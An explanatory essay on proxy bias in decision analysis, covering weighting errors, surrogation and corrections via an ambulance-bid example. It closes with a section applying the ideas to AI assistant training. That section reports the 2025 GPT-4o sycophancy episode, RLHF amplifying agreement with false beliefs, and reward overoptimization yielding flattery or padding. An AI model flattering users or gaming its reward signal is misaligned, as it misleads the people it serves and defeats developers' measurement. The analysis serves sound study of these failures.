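A general tendency towards even weights would also raise the weight of any attribute that deserves little, including a weak proxy. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reviews experiments in which swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones. In the emissions example, this tendency could raise the weight of emissions from the correct 0.375 towards 0.5, but not to 0.6, the weight copied from illness,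 because 0.6 is more than an even split.

### Ranges that people overlook

The weight of an attribute should grow with its range. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested whether people's weights do this in two experiments with three methods. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Swing weights and weights from trade-off questions did, but less than they should have. Trade-off questions also gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber report that people also adjusted their weights too little under both methods tested.

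The same error can affect what people are willing to pay. Somerville (2022, *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*) ran a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of better and worse versions of several products. Adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17 per cent more. Somerville concludes that the results fit relative thinking, a theory in which a dollar matters less when prices are further apart.

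This happens when the weight of price grows too little as its range grows, so each dollar counts for less. The regulator who kept the old weights after the range of cost halved made the same mistake in reverse, so each pound counted for too much.

Range insensitivity may be the same error as proxy bias. A regulator who gives emissions the same weight as illness overlooks how little of the range of illness the emissions account for, much as a car buyer might ignore how little the prices differ. The buyer can at least see the prices, but the regulator's table shows tonnes of emissions instead of cases prevented. If this explanation is right, the overweighting that Fischer and colleagues found in 1987 needs no separate explanation.

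### Numbers beside words

A proxy often comes as a number, while people can only describe the objective behind it in words. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give an attribute more weight when it is shown as a number. They ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and preregistered each one, publishing its plan in advance. Participants chose between two options, each better on one attribute. The researchers randomly decided which attribute appeared as a number and which as words, symbols or a bar.

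In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. The five-star hotel was chosen by 51.6 per cent when the rating was shown as a number and the price as a row of cash symbols, and by 33.0 per cent when the price was shown as a number and the rating as a row of stars. The table gives this result and four others. The effect size, Cohen's h, measures the gap between two percentages, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.

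| Option | Chosen when its stronger attribute was the number | Chosen when its weaker attribute was the number | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.36 |
| Conference site with better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.38 |
| Worker with the better maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.25 |
| Charity with the better financial score | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.62 |

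Misunderstanding the words cannot explain all of this. In the conference experiment, people had a key in front of them showing, for example, that "excellent" meant 5. Another experiment compared the mixed format with two uniform ones. Participants chose which of two engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. When both attributes were numbers, 27.9 per cent chose the engineer more likely to advance, and when both were words, 32.7 per cent did, which is not a significant difference. The figure was 44.2 per cent when only the chance of advancement was a number and 21.8 per cent when only the chance of staying was.

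Chang and colleagues explain the effect by comparison fluency, which is how easily people can use information to judge differences. They tested this with a choice between two park projects, one of greater benefit to the community and the other more efficient. One attribute was shown as a number and the other as a bar. With scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1 per cent of participants chose the project of greater benefit when benefit was shown as a number, and 75.0 per cent did when efficiency was. When other participants saw the same scores written as 51/68 and 23/92, the figures were 72.7 and 78.4 per cent. The awkward fractions therefore slightly reversed the effect, and people leaned towards the project that was better on the attribute shown as a bar.

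The effect was also weaker among people who said they were uncomfortable with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no significant difference. People did not seem to treat a number as a sign that an attribute matters. In a choice between restaurants, 72.4 per cent said cost was the more important attribute when cost was given as a number, and 76.4 per cent said so when travel time was given as a number.

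Most of these experiments show a different error from proxy bias, because changing the format changes an attribute's weight without changing what it measures. The experiment with the maths scores is an exception. Participants hired a real worker and earned money for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They could see the worker's scores in a maths game and a game about angles, both proxies for skill at trivia. The maths score was the better predictor. When the angles score was the one shown as a number, people relied on it more and earned 6 per cent less.

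People can therefore give extra weight to the worse of two proxies because it is expressed as a number. This effect may also add to proxy bias when the alternative is a constructed scale with written levels, such as the one for noise at home. But it can't explain why people overweight a proxy when both the proxy and the objective appear as equally simple numbers.

### Measures that replace the strategy

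Managers may lose sight of a strategy and act as though the measure of it were the strategy itself. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, and *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) studies it. For example, a bank that wants lasting relationships with its customers might count the accounts each customer holds. A manager who surrogates will open accounts that customers do not need and believe that the strategy is working.

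Choi, Hecht and Tayler found more surrogation when managers' pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. But a manager who is paid for opening accounts may know that customers do not want them, so managers can chase a paid measure without mistaking what it means. In later experiments, which provide stronger evidence, Tayler and other colleagues found surrogation even when pay did not depend on the measure.

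Surrogation goes further than proxy bias. A regulator with proxy bias still cares about illness but misjudges how much of it a tonne of pollutant causes, while one who has surrogated cares about the tonnes themselves. If both learned that a new filter had made the remaining emissions harmless, the first should at least reconsider further cuts, but the second might keep cutting as before.

### Expressing someone else's preferences

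People can also give attributes the wrong weights when they are shown the correct values and have nothing to infer. Huber and colleagues asked 80 business students to imagine working for a company that sells skiing holidays. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued each level of five attributes, such as price, the quality of the slopes and the chance of good snow. The most important attribute had 36 per cent of the total weight. After some training, the students applied the company's values in 18 choices, 18 ratings and 18 matching questions, and earned more for accuracy.

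In the matching questions, students gave 46 per cent too much weight to the attribute they had to adjust, so its share rose from 36 to about 53 per cent. Some students adjusted price and others adjusted waiting time or slope quality, with much the same result. In a second study, with 60 students and more complicated values, the excess was 23 per cent. In neither study did students overweight this attribute when making choices or giving ratings.

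Huber and colleagues suggest that students started from the number in the question and adjusted too little. In one training question, a holiday with a 50 per cent chance of good snow cost $300, and the students had to price one with a 90 per cent chance. The correct answer was $570. Someone who starts at $300 and stops at $450 values the better chance of good snow at $150 instead of $270, and so gives each dollar too much weight.

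People made a different mistake in choices and ratings, paying too much attention to bad levels. In the first study, moving from the worst level of an attribute to the middle one should have counted for half of the attribute's weight, but it counted for about 70 per cent in choices and 59 per cent in ratings.

The students knew what every attribute was worth, so none of this is proxy bias. But it does mean that the way an analyst asks about a proxy can change its weight. An official is likely to give too much weight to the unit the answer has to be in, which is tonnes if the question is how many tonnes of emissions would justify spending £5 million, and pounds if it is how many pounds it is worth to remove 100 tonnes. Huber and colleagues cite an experiment by Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt in which price got ten times as much weight when people always answered in prices as it did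 under three other methods.

### When the extra weight is justified

Sometimes a new measure gets more weight because it reminds people of something they care about. Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues (2017), in *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture*, studied this with fuel economy, which a car label can give as gallons per 100 miles, annual fuel cost or a greenhouse gas rating from 1 to 10. They call these translated attributes because each can be worked out from the others. In one of their choices, a car costs $25,799 to buy and $2,775 a year to fuel, and a more efficient one costs $29,999 and $2,220. The efficient car is $1,425 more expensive over five years, so a buyer needs a reason other than saving money to choose it.

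In the first experiment, 320 people made nine such choices and answered a questionnaire about their environmental values. People with stronger environmental values were more likely to choose the efficient car, but only if they saw the greenhouse gas rating. This extra weight does not look like an error, because fuel economy serves two objectives, saving money and protecting the climate, just as cutting the pollutant in the earlier example served both health and forests. People who saw only the fuel cost seem to have left the climate out.

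A later experiment with 606 people supports this explanation. Some answered the questionnaire before choosing, and some watched a short tutorial on how fuel costs relate to emissions. In either case, people's choices matched their environmental values even when they saw only the fuel cost. The rating did not change those values, since people who had seen it scored about the same on the questionnaire as those who had not.

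Not all the extra weight was justified, however. In the first experiment, people chose the efficient car more often when they saw two measures of fuel economy than when they saw one, whichever measures they were. Someone who only wants to save money has no new objective to consider when gallons per 100 miles is added to annual fuel cost, so that person is counting the same saving twice. The experiments also show that the rating moved the right people in the right direction, but they do not show how much weight the climate deserved, so the rating could have moved those people too far.

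In *This way, please*, Mertens, Hahnel and Brosch (2020) found a similar shift with washing machines. In their first study, 179 students chose between pairs of machines, knowing the price, popularity, and energy and water use of each. About two weeks later they faced the same choices again, with running costs, carbon emissions and a rating of environmental friendliness added. The share of efficient choices rose from 63 to 81 per cent.

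A second study, with 701 people in Germany, showed each person only one of these measures, or none in a control group. The environmental rating, which ran from "insufficient" to "excellent", greatly increased efficient choices. Running costs in money and carbon emissions in kilograms had no significant effect. If the rating had worked only by reminding people that they cared about the climate, the emissions figure should have worked too. The rating may have worked better because it was easier to judge, since most people do not know whether a given number of kilograms is a lot for a washing machine. Mertens and colleagues cannot rule out that some people took the rating as a hint about which machine to choose.

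This can be reconciled with Chang and colleagues' finding that numbers attract more weight than words. Their numbers were mostly familiar, such as hotel prices and scores out of 100, and the effect disappeared when they used awkward fractions. In both sets of experiments, people gave more weight to whatever was easier to judge. This tendency would favour a proxy with a simple score over a direct measure in an unfamiliar unit, even if both were numbers.

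## Correcting for proxy bias

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest two corrections for proxy bias. An analyst can avoid proxy attributes, or can build a model that relates the proxy to the fundamental objective and have the decision maker weight only the objective. Avoiding the proxy makes sense as the first step, because the decision maker then has no link between proxy and objective to misjudge.

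### Replacing the proxy

Suppose a health authority plans to compare companies' bids to run its ambulances by average response time and annual cost. Response time is a proxy for survival. An analyst could replace it with a natural attribute, the number of people a year who survive a cardiac arrest. For an objective with no natural unit, such as relieving pain, the analyst could construct a scale.

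Dropping the proxy from the analysis removes proxy bias by definition, since nobody can then overweight it. Someone still has to forecast how many people would survive under each bid, but doctors can do that before the authority's board sets any weights.

Sometimes the analyst has to keep the proxy. The authority may have to publish its weights before it sees any bids. A company can promise a response time but not a number of survivors, because survival also depends on the hospital.

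### Modelling the link

When experts and decision makers build a model together, according to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, the experts typically estimate how the options perform and the decision makers supply the weights. An analyst can divide the work on a proxy in the same way:

1. Ask experts what the best and worst levels of the proxy imply for the objective, and ask about a level or two in between.
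2. Record how unsure they are.
3. Ask the decision maker what the change in the objective is worth, and calculate the proxy's weight from the two answers.
4. Turn the weight back into a trade-off in real units and show it to the decision maker.
5. If the decision maker rejects the trade-off, find out which answer was wrong and change that answer.

The authority expects average response times between 6 and 12 minutes, and costs that differ by up to £8 million a year. Its doctors estimate that 9 people a year would survive a cardiac arrest with an average response time of 12 minutes, 10 with 9 minutes and 12 with 6 minutes. They are unsure of these figures, and think that cutting the average from 12 minutes to 6 could save one to five more people a year, with each number equally likely. The analyst asks about this difference instead of the number of survivors at each response time, because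 much of what the doctors don't know, such as how many people will have a cardiac arrest, affects both numbers.

The board values saving a life at £2 million. Three more survivors are therefore worth £6 million, so the weights of response time and cost are in the ratio 6 to 8, which gives 0.43 for response time and 0.57 for cost. An average of 9 minutes scores one third rather than one half, because cutting the first three minutes saves only one of the three people.

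Before the doctors gave their estimates, the board had weighted the two attributes directly, with 100 points for response time and 50 for cost. Those weights imply that the six minutes are worth £16 million, or £5.3 million a life. The analyst can show the board that figure next to its own £2 million and ask which it believes.

The board may also object to the calculated weight, which values a cut from 12 minutes to 9 at only £2 million a year. Its members could have a good reason. They might now value a life at more than £2 million, or know of evidence that the doctors have overlooked. In this case, one member points out that people with broken hips also wait for ambulances, and are in pain while they do. The board decides that relieving this pain is worth £1.5 million for the first three minutes and £0.5 million for the next three. The whole range of response time is then worth £8 million,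 so response time and cost each get a weight of 0.5.

| Bid | Average response | Extra cost a year | Net value, board's direct weights | Net value, survival only | Net value, survival and pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 minutes | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| B | 9 minutes | £3m | +£5m | −£1m | +£0.5m |
| C | 6 minutes | £8m | +£8m | −£2m | £0 |

The board would have chosen C with its direct weights and A with the first calculated weight, but it chooses B once the model includes pain. If the members had still wanted more weight on response time without giving a reason, the analyst should have suspected that the original bias was back. Letting them raise the weight until it felt right would have undone the correction.

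The link also has to hold for every bid. A company could lower its average response time by sending a motorcyclist who arrives quickly but cannot take anyone to hospital. The doctors based their estimates on ordinary ambulances, so the analyst would have to ask them about such a bid separately.

### Why the number of attributes matters

John Butler, James Dyer and Jianmin Jia simulated a similar approach in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (2006). The approach beat direct weighting except in decisions with few attributes and objectives.

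A rough calculation suggests why direct weighting could work adequately in small problems. Suppose each judgement is typically off by 20 per cent in either direction. If a proxy serves one objective, modelling the link means multiplying a judgement about the link by a judgement about the objective's value, and the product is typically off by about 29 per cent. Weighting the proxy directly takes only one judgement, which may well be more accurate if the link is simple.

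Now suppose the proxy serves four objectives equally. The analyst adds four products, and the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so the typical error falls to about 14 per cent. A person weighting the proxy directly has to combine four links and four values in their head, which probably makes the direct weight less accurate.

Other research on splitting judgements into parts has had mixed results. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, analysed how random errors in the parts build up and identified when splitting makes the overall judgement more consistent. In an experiment, Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, found that splitting measurably improved people's judgements, but that the number of attributes made no significant difference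 to the random error. *Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* argues that how far an analyst splits a judgement can matter considerably. All three works concern dividing an overall judgement of an option into attributes, which is not quite the same as dividing a proxy's weight into a link and a value.

The simulations also deal mainly with random error. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, another simulation, assumes that people's weights are "unbiased but subject to random error". But proxy bias pushes weights in one direction. The regulator who gave emissions the same weight as illness valued them at two and a half times their worth, and a random error of 29 per cent is small by comparison. Modelling the link may therefore be worthwhile even with two attributes, although the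 2006 simulations found no advantage in problems that small.

### Cross-checks and their own errors

Even after modelling the link, the board must still judge what survival is worth compared with money, and it can get that wrong too. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most analysts ask for swing weights and check them against a few trade-off questions. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because people may pay too little attention to the range with both methods. Proxy bias may itself come from overlooking the range, in which case this check could miss it completely.

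In trade-off questions, the choice of yardstick, the attribute with which people compare each of the others, can also distort the weights. Sun and colleagues tested this with 336 people from six European countries, who compared imaginary apartments by rent, length of commute and distance to the shops. One participant thought that cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000 was as good as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. Given how this person valued different rents, the answer implied that the commute was 42 per cent as important as rent.

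The same person's other answers gave a different figure. Having shops 100 metres away instead of 500 was worth as much as cutting the rent to €1,200, and also as much as cutting the commute to 10 kilometres. Comparing rent and the commute by how each traded off against distance to the shops made the commute half as important as rent.

Sun and colleagues calculated everyone's weights in both ways, and then with a method that looks for the weights that best fit all the answers. The averages were:

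| Attribute, by the person's own ranking | Most important attribute as yardstick | Least important attribute as yardstick | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Their explanation is anchoring. People start from the worst level of the attribute they are adjusting and stop too soon, which makes the other attribute look less valuable than it is. When the most important attribute is the yardstick, people adjust it to match the middle attribute, which then gets too little weight. The middle attribute gets too much weight when the yardstick is the least important attribute, because people then adjust the middle attribute instead.

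The average differences were modest, but they affected the rankings. Sun and colleagues applied each person's two sets of weights to 100 sets of five simulated apartments. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.69, so roughly 15 per cent of the pairs were ordered differently in the two rankings. For one person, the weight of the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two methods.

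The ambulance decision could be just as sensitive to the choice of yardstick. It now has three objectives, and cost has the largest range in money, followed by survival and then pain. If the analyst asks for every answer in pounds, cost is the yardstick and survival is in the middle. In the experiment, the middle attribute's average weight was 46 per cent of the top attribute's with one yardstick and 60 per cent with the other, an increase of about 30 per cent. A change of that size would raise the board's value of a life from £2 million to £2.6 million, and bid C would then beat B.

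Sun and colleagues conclude that combining the two sets of questions reduces the bias. The combined weights fall between the other two or match one of them, but that is expected because they come from the same answers. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the experiment shows that the yardstick affects the weights but not which weights were closest to the truth. Combining also takes more comparisons, 17 instead of 9 for ten attributes.

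The wording of a trade-off question can also affect the answer, because losing three survivors may feel worse than gaining three feels good. Sun studied this loss aversion and examined remedies for it, including asking each question both as a gain and as a loss. For the ambulance bids, the analyst could ask what the board would pay to gain three survivors and what saving would make up for losing three. If B ranks first with both answers, the board does not need to decide which answer is better.

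### When the experts are guessing too

The doctors' estimate of the link is itself a guess, so modelling it partly just moves the guesswork from the board to the doctors. But a board that weights the proxy directly makes the same guess without stating it. Once the doctors write theirs down, the authority can later compare it with the number of people who survived.

Writing down the uncertainty also shows whether it matters. Suppose that, whatever the total, one third of the extra survivors come from the first three minutes. The best bid then depends on how many more people survive with an average of 6 minutes instead of 12:

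| Extra survivors a year | Best bid | Net value of best bid | Net value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | £0 | −£0.8m |
| 2 | A | £0 | −£0.2m |
| 3 | B | £0.5m | £0.5m |
| 4 | C | £2.0m | £1.2m |
| 5 | C | £4.0m | £1.8m |
| Average | – | £1.3m | £0.5m |

B is the best bid on the doctors' average estimate, but it is best for only one of the five possible numbers. If the authority could learn the true number before it published its weights, it would gain £0.8 million a year on average. A good study of local survival rates may therefore be worth paying for. But more research would have been wasted in the earlier decision about halving emissions, because no plausible link made the measure worth its cost.

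If the doctors refuse to give probabilities, the analyst can work out the thresholds instead. A is best if fewer than about 2.3 more people would survive, and C is best if more than about 3.4 would. Doctors who cannot estimate the number may still be able to say which side of a threshold it is on.

Experts also have biases. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe overconfidence as a serious problem when experts give a range for an uncertain number, because their ranges tend to be too narrow. If the doctors had said two to four extra survivors, the authority would have undervalued a study. Training has done little to correct this, but it helps to name a number and ask how likely the truth is to exceed it, rather than name a probability and ask for the number. Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023) tested ways to deal with such narrow ranges in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing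 techniques to reduce overprecision*.

Deliberate caution could be a bigger problem for proxies. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that environmental risk analyses often use "conservative" estimates to avoid understating a danger. An epidemiologist who does this exaggerates how much illness each tonne causes and so gives emissions too much weight, which is the error the model was supposed to correct. Doctors who cautiously assumed five extra survivors would lead the board to choose C, although C is worth £0.5 million a year less than B on the average they actually expect. Analysts should ask experts for their best estimate and leave any caution to the decision maker.

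One way to detect a slanted estimate is to offer an imaginary bet. If a doctor's middle estimate is three survivors, the doctor should be equally happy to bet on a higher or a lower number. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts strongly prefer one side and are then easy to persuade to move their estimate.

Using several experts also helps. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend a procedure from a study of risks at nuclear power plants. The experts exchange views, carry out their own studies, and meet again to discuss their methods but not their numbers. Analysts then interview each expert alone, show everyone the results, discuss the disagreements, and let people change their answers before averaging them. Because the experts do not have to agree, the final range can reflect all their opinions. The procedure takes a lot of time, so it suits decisions about a nuclear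 plant better than those about a small contract.

### Do the corrections work in practice?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether replacing a proxy or modelling its link to the objective reduces proxy bias in real decisions. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt acknowledge that analysts use many "best practices" against biases but researchers have tested few of them in experiments. The 1987 experiment by Fischer and colleagues is evidence that the bias exists, but not that either correction works.

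In their review of research on anchoring, Sun and colleagues report that warnings, training and rewards for accuracy often have only a limited effect, while changing the structure of the task has worked more consistently. This gives some reason for optimism about both corrections for proxy bias, since they change the task. Telling the board that people tend to overweight response time would probably help less, because its members would still not know how much less weight to give it.

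These corrections are hard to test. The 1987 experiment judged the weights people gave to emissions against their own answers about illness. When researchers model the link between emissions and illness, they calculate the weight for emissions from those same answers, so it would pass the test automatically, even if the answers were badly wrong. Researchers could avoid this problem by training people to apply someone else's known values, as Huber and colleagues did.

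A test in real decisions would need an outcome that researchers can count. Ambulance contracts might be suitable, because a health authority can record both response times and survivors. Researchers could randomly assign some authorities to weight response time directly and others to model its link to survival, then compare which bids they chose, what they paid and how many patients lived.

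## Measurable stand-ins in the training of AI assistants

Companies that train AI assistants face much the same problem as the health authority. They want an assistant to help its users, but nobody can measure help directly across millions of conversations, so they train on ratings, thumbs-ups and scores, and have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Feedback signals as attributes

An assistant begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, feedback signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the assistant behaves.

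People cannot rate every answer, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings people would give. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Developers then train the assistant on these predictions.

If the objective is to help the user, the common signals fall into these types:

| Feedback signal | Type of attribute | Reason |
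|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a sum, or code that passes its tests | Natural, if a correct result is all the user wants | It measures correctness directly |
| Score against a written rubric | Constructed, if the criteria describe a helpful answer | Somebody defined the criteria for the purpose |
| A rater's choice between two answers | Proxy | It shows which answer looked better to the rater |
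| A reward model's score | Proxy | It predicts the rater's choice |
| Thumbs-up or heart | Proxy | It shows that the user liked the answer at the time |
| Whether the user comes back | Proxy | People also come back out of habit |

Some of these could fit a different category. Detailed guidelines bring a rater's choice closer to a constructed attribute because they define a helpful answer. Tests that cover only part of what a program should do are a proxy for working code.

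### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

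The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new feedback signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company did not publish how it weighted the signals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal.

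For example, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while a newly added thumbs-up signal scores them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs-up signal has a weight of 0.1 and the primary signal 0.9, the honest answer wins by 0.67 to 0.62. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.61, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher. The thumbs-up signal deserves some weight because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but only for what it adds to the primary signal as a measure of how much an answer helps.

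OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained on the same ratings was likely to do well in them. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial liked the model, and later said this was the wrong decision.

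In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy, but people can stay satisfied for years with an adviser who flatters them. In its second account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, offer some users an early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over bad behaviour even if the metrics were good. These changes do more to address the original problem because they add information that thumbs-up ratings leave out.

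*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a modest bias in ratings can grow during training. In the standard formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and agreeing always earns one point more than correcting the user. Training then makes it agree 40 per cent of the time if β is 1, 65 per cent if β is 2 and 83 per cent if β is 3. A model that starts out agreeing only 1 per cent of the time reaches 7 per cent when β is 2, so knowing the facts well gives some protection.

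Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy rising above its original level.

### How much is a heart worth?

Meta has published an experiment with the weights themselves. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of an assistant. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts got 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (The signals applied to separate sets of prompts, so these are not quite the weights of an additive model.)

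With real users, the weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7 per cent and the weight of 0.3 by 28 per cent. The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. Han and colleagues think 0.1 is a good balance.

They chose hearts partly because users who give more of them are more likely to return. Users whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. But only about 0.1 per cent of messages get a heart, so a 28 per cent increase brings the rate to about 0.13 per cent. If the link were causal and held for such small changes, the extra hearts would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02 per cent. Hearts may matter for other reasons, but this rough calculation suggests that the range of the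 proxy covers very little of the range of the objective, so the proxy deserves a low weight.

Han and colleagues also report that too much training on hearts led to repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye attracts hearts whether or not the answer helped.

### Why the right weight is not enough

Hearts may indicate satisfaction fairly well among ordinary answers but poorly among answers a model writes after long training on hearts. This error is different from giving an attribute the wrong weight, and it can occur even when there is only one attribute.

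Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus noise, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with an average of 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a developer who picks the answer with the highest score gets, on average, half the gain that the score suggests. The table assumes that both variances are 1. Its last column also assumes that scores above 4 usually come from flattery or padding, so each point above 4 lowers the expected value by half a point.

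| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Its average value | Its average value if the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The correct weight for this proxy is half a unit of value per point. With that weight, the developer can estimate the gain from generating more answers and decide whether it justifies the extra computation. But halving every score doesn't change which answer ranks highest. Someone who could see the true values would get 2.5 from 100 answers instead of 1.8, and no weight on the score can recover the difference. When the relationship between score and value no longer holds, choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 makes the result worse.

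The harm a proxy does depends on how its errors are distributed as well as how large they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. It proves that if such errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, the expected value of the selected answers falls back to the average as the required score rises, because almost all of the highest scores are due to huge errors.

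Under strong optimisation, even a small error in the weights can also lead to a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an intermediate goal to reach a final one. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the agent may score highest by staying there and collecting that reward repeatedly. Keeney warned about this confusion of means and fundamental objectives.

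### From theory to measurement

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a proxy omits some of the attributes people care about. Their example is a system that recommends content. Its true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but designers include only the first two in the proxy. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100.

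Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6.4, and none can fall below zero. The total is 18.8. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. Omitting an attribute gives it a weight of zero, so the weights are wrong from the start, but the mistake does no harm at first.

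Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete set of attributes eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They suggest making the system leave omitted attributes unchanged, or having people revise the proxy at regular intervals. Keeping omitted attributes unchanged is hard when nobody has listed them. OpenAI's withdrawal of its update looks like a late version of revising the proxy.

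Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. A large reward model stood in for people and labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then selected answers with the smaller models and checked them with the large one. The true score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

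where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d is α/2β. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Normal noise like that in the table cannot make the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any that the reward model had learned from.

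*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) extended this work to the amount of data. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developer lets the model move from its original answers. Moving further than about log M adds nothing and risks making the answers worse. In the simplest form of the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40 per cent.

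The formula fitted their experiments closely, although a formula without the square root fitted some of them almost as well. Both studies used a model in place of human raters, so neither captures errors people make when judging answers, such as preferring flattery.

### Rubrics as constructed attributes

A rubric replaces an overall rating with a list of criteria for a good answer. HealthBench, a test from 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health and about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote for them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training as well. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second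 language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

This is the additive model with two levels for every attribute. The weights come from general labels of importance, and nobody compares one improvement with another the way the council did for its noise scale.

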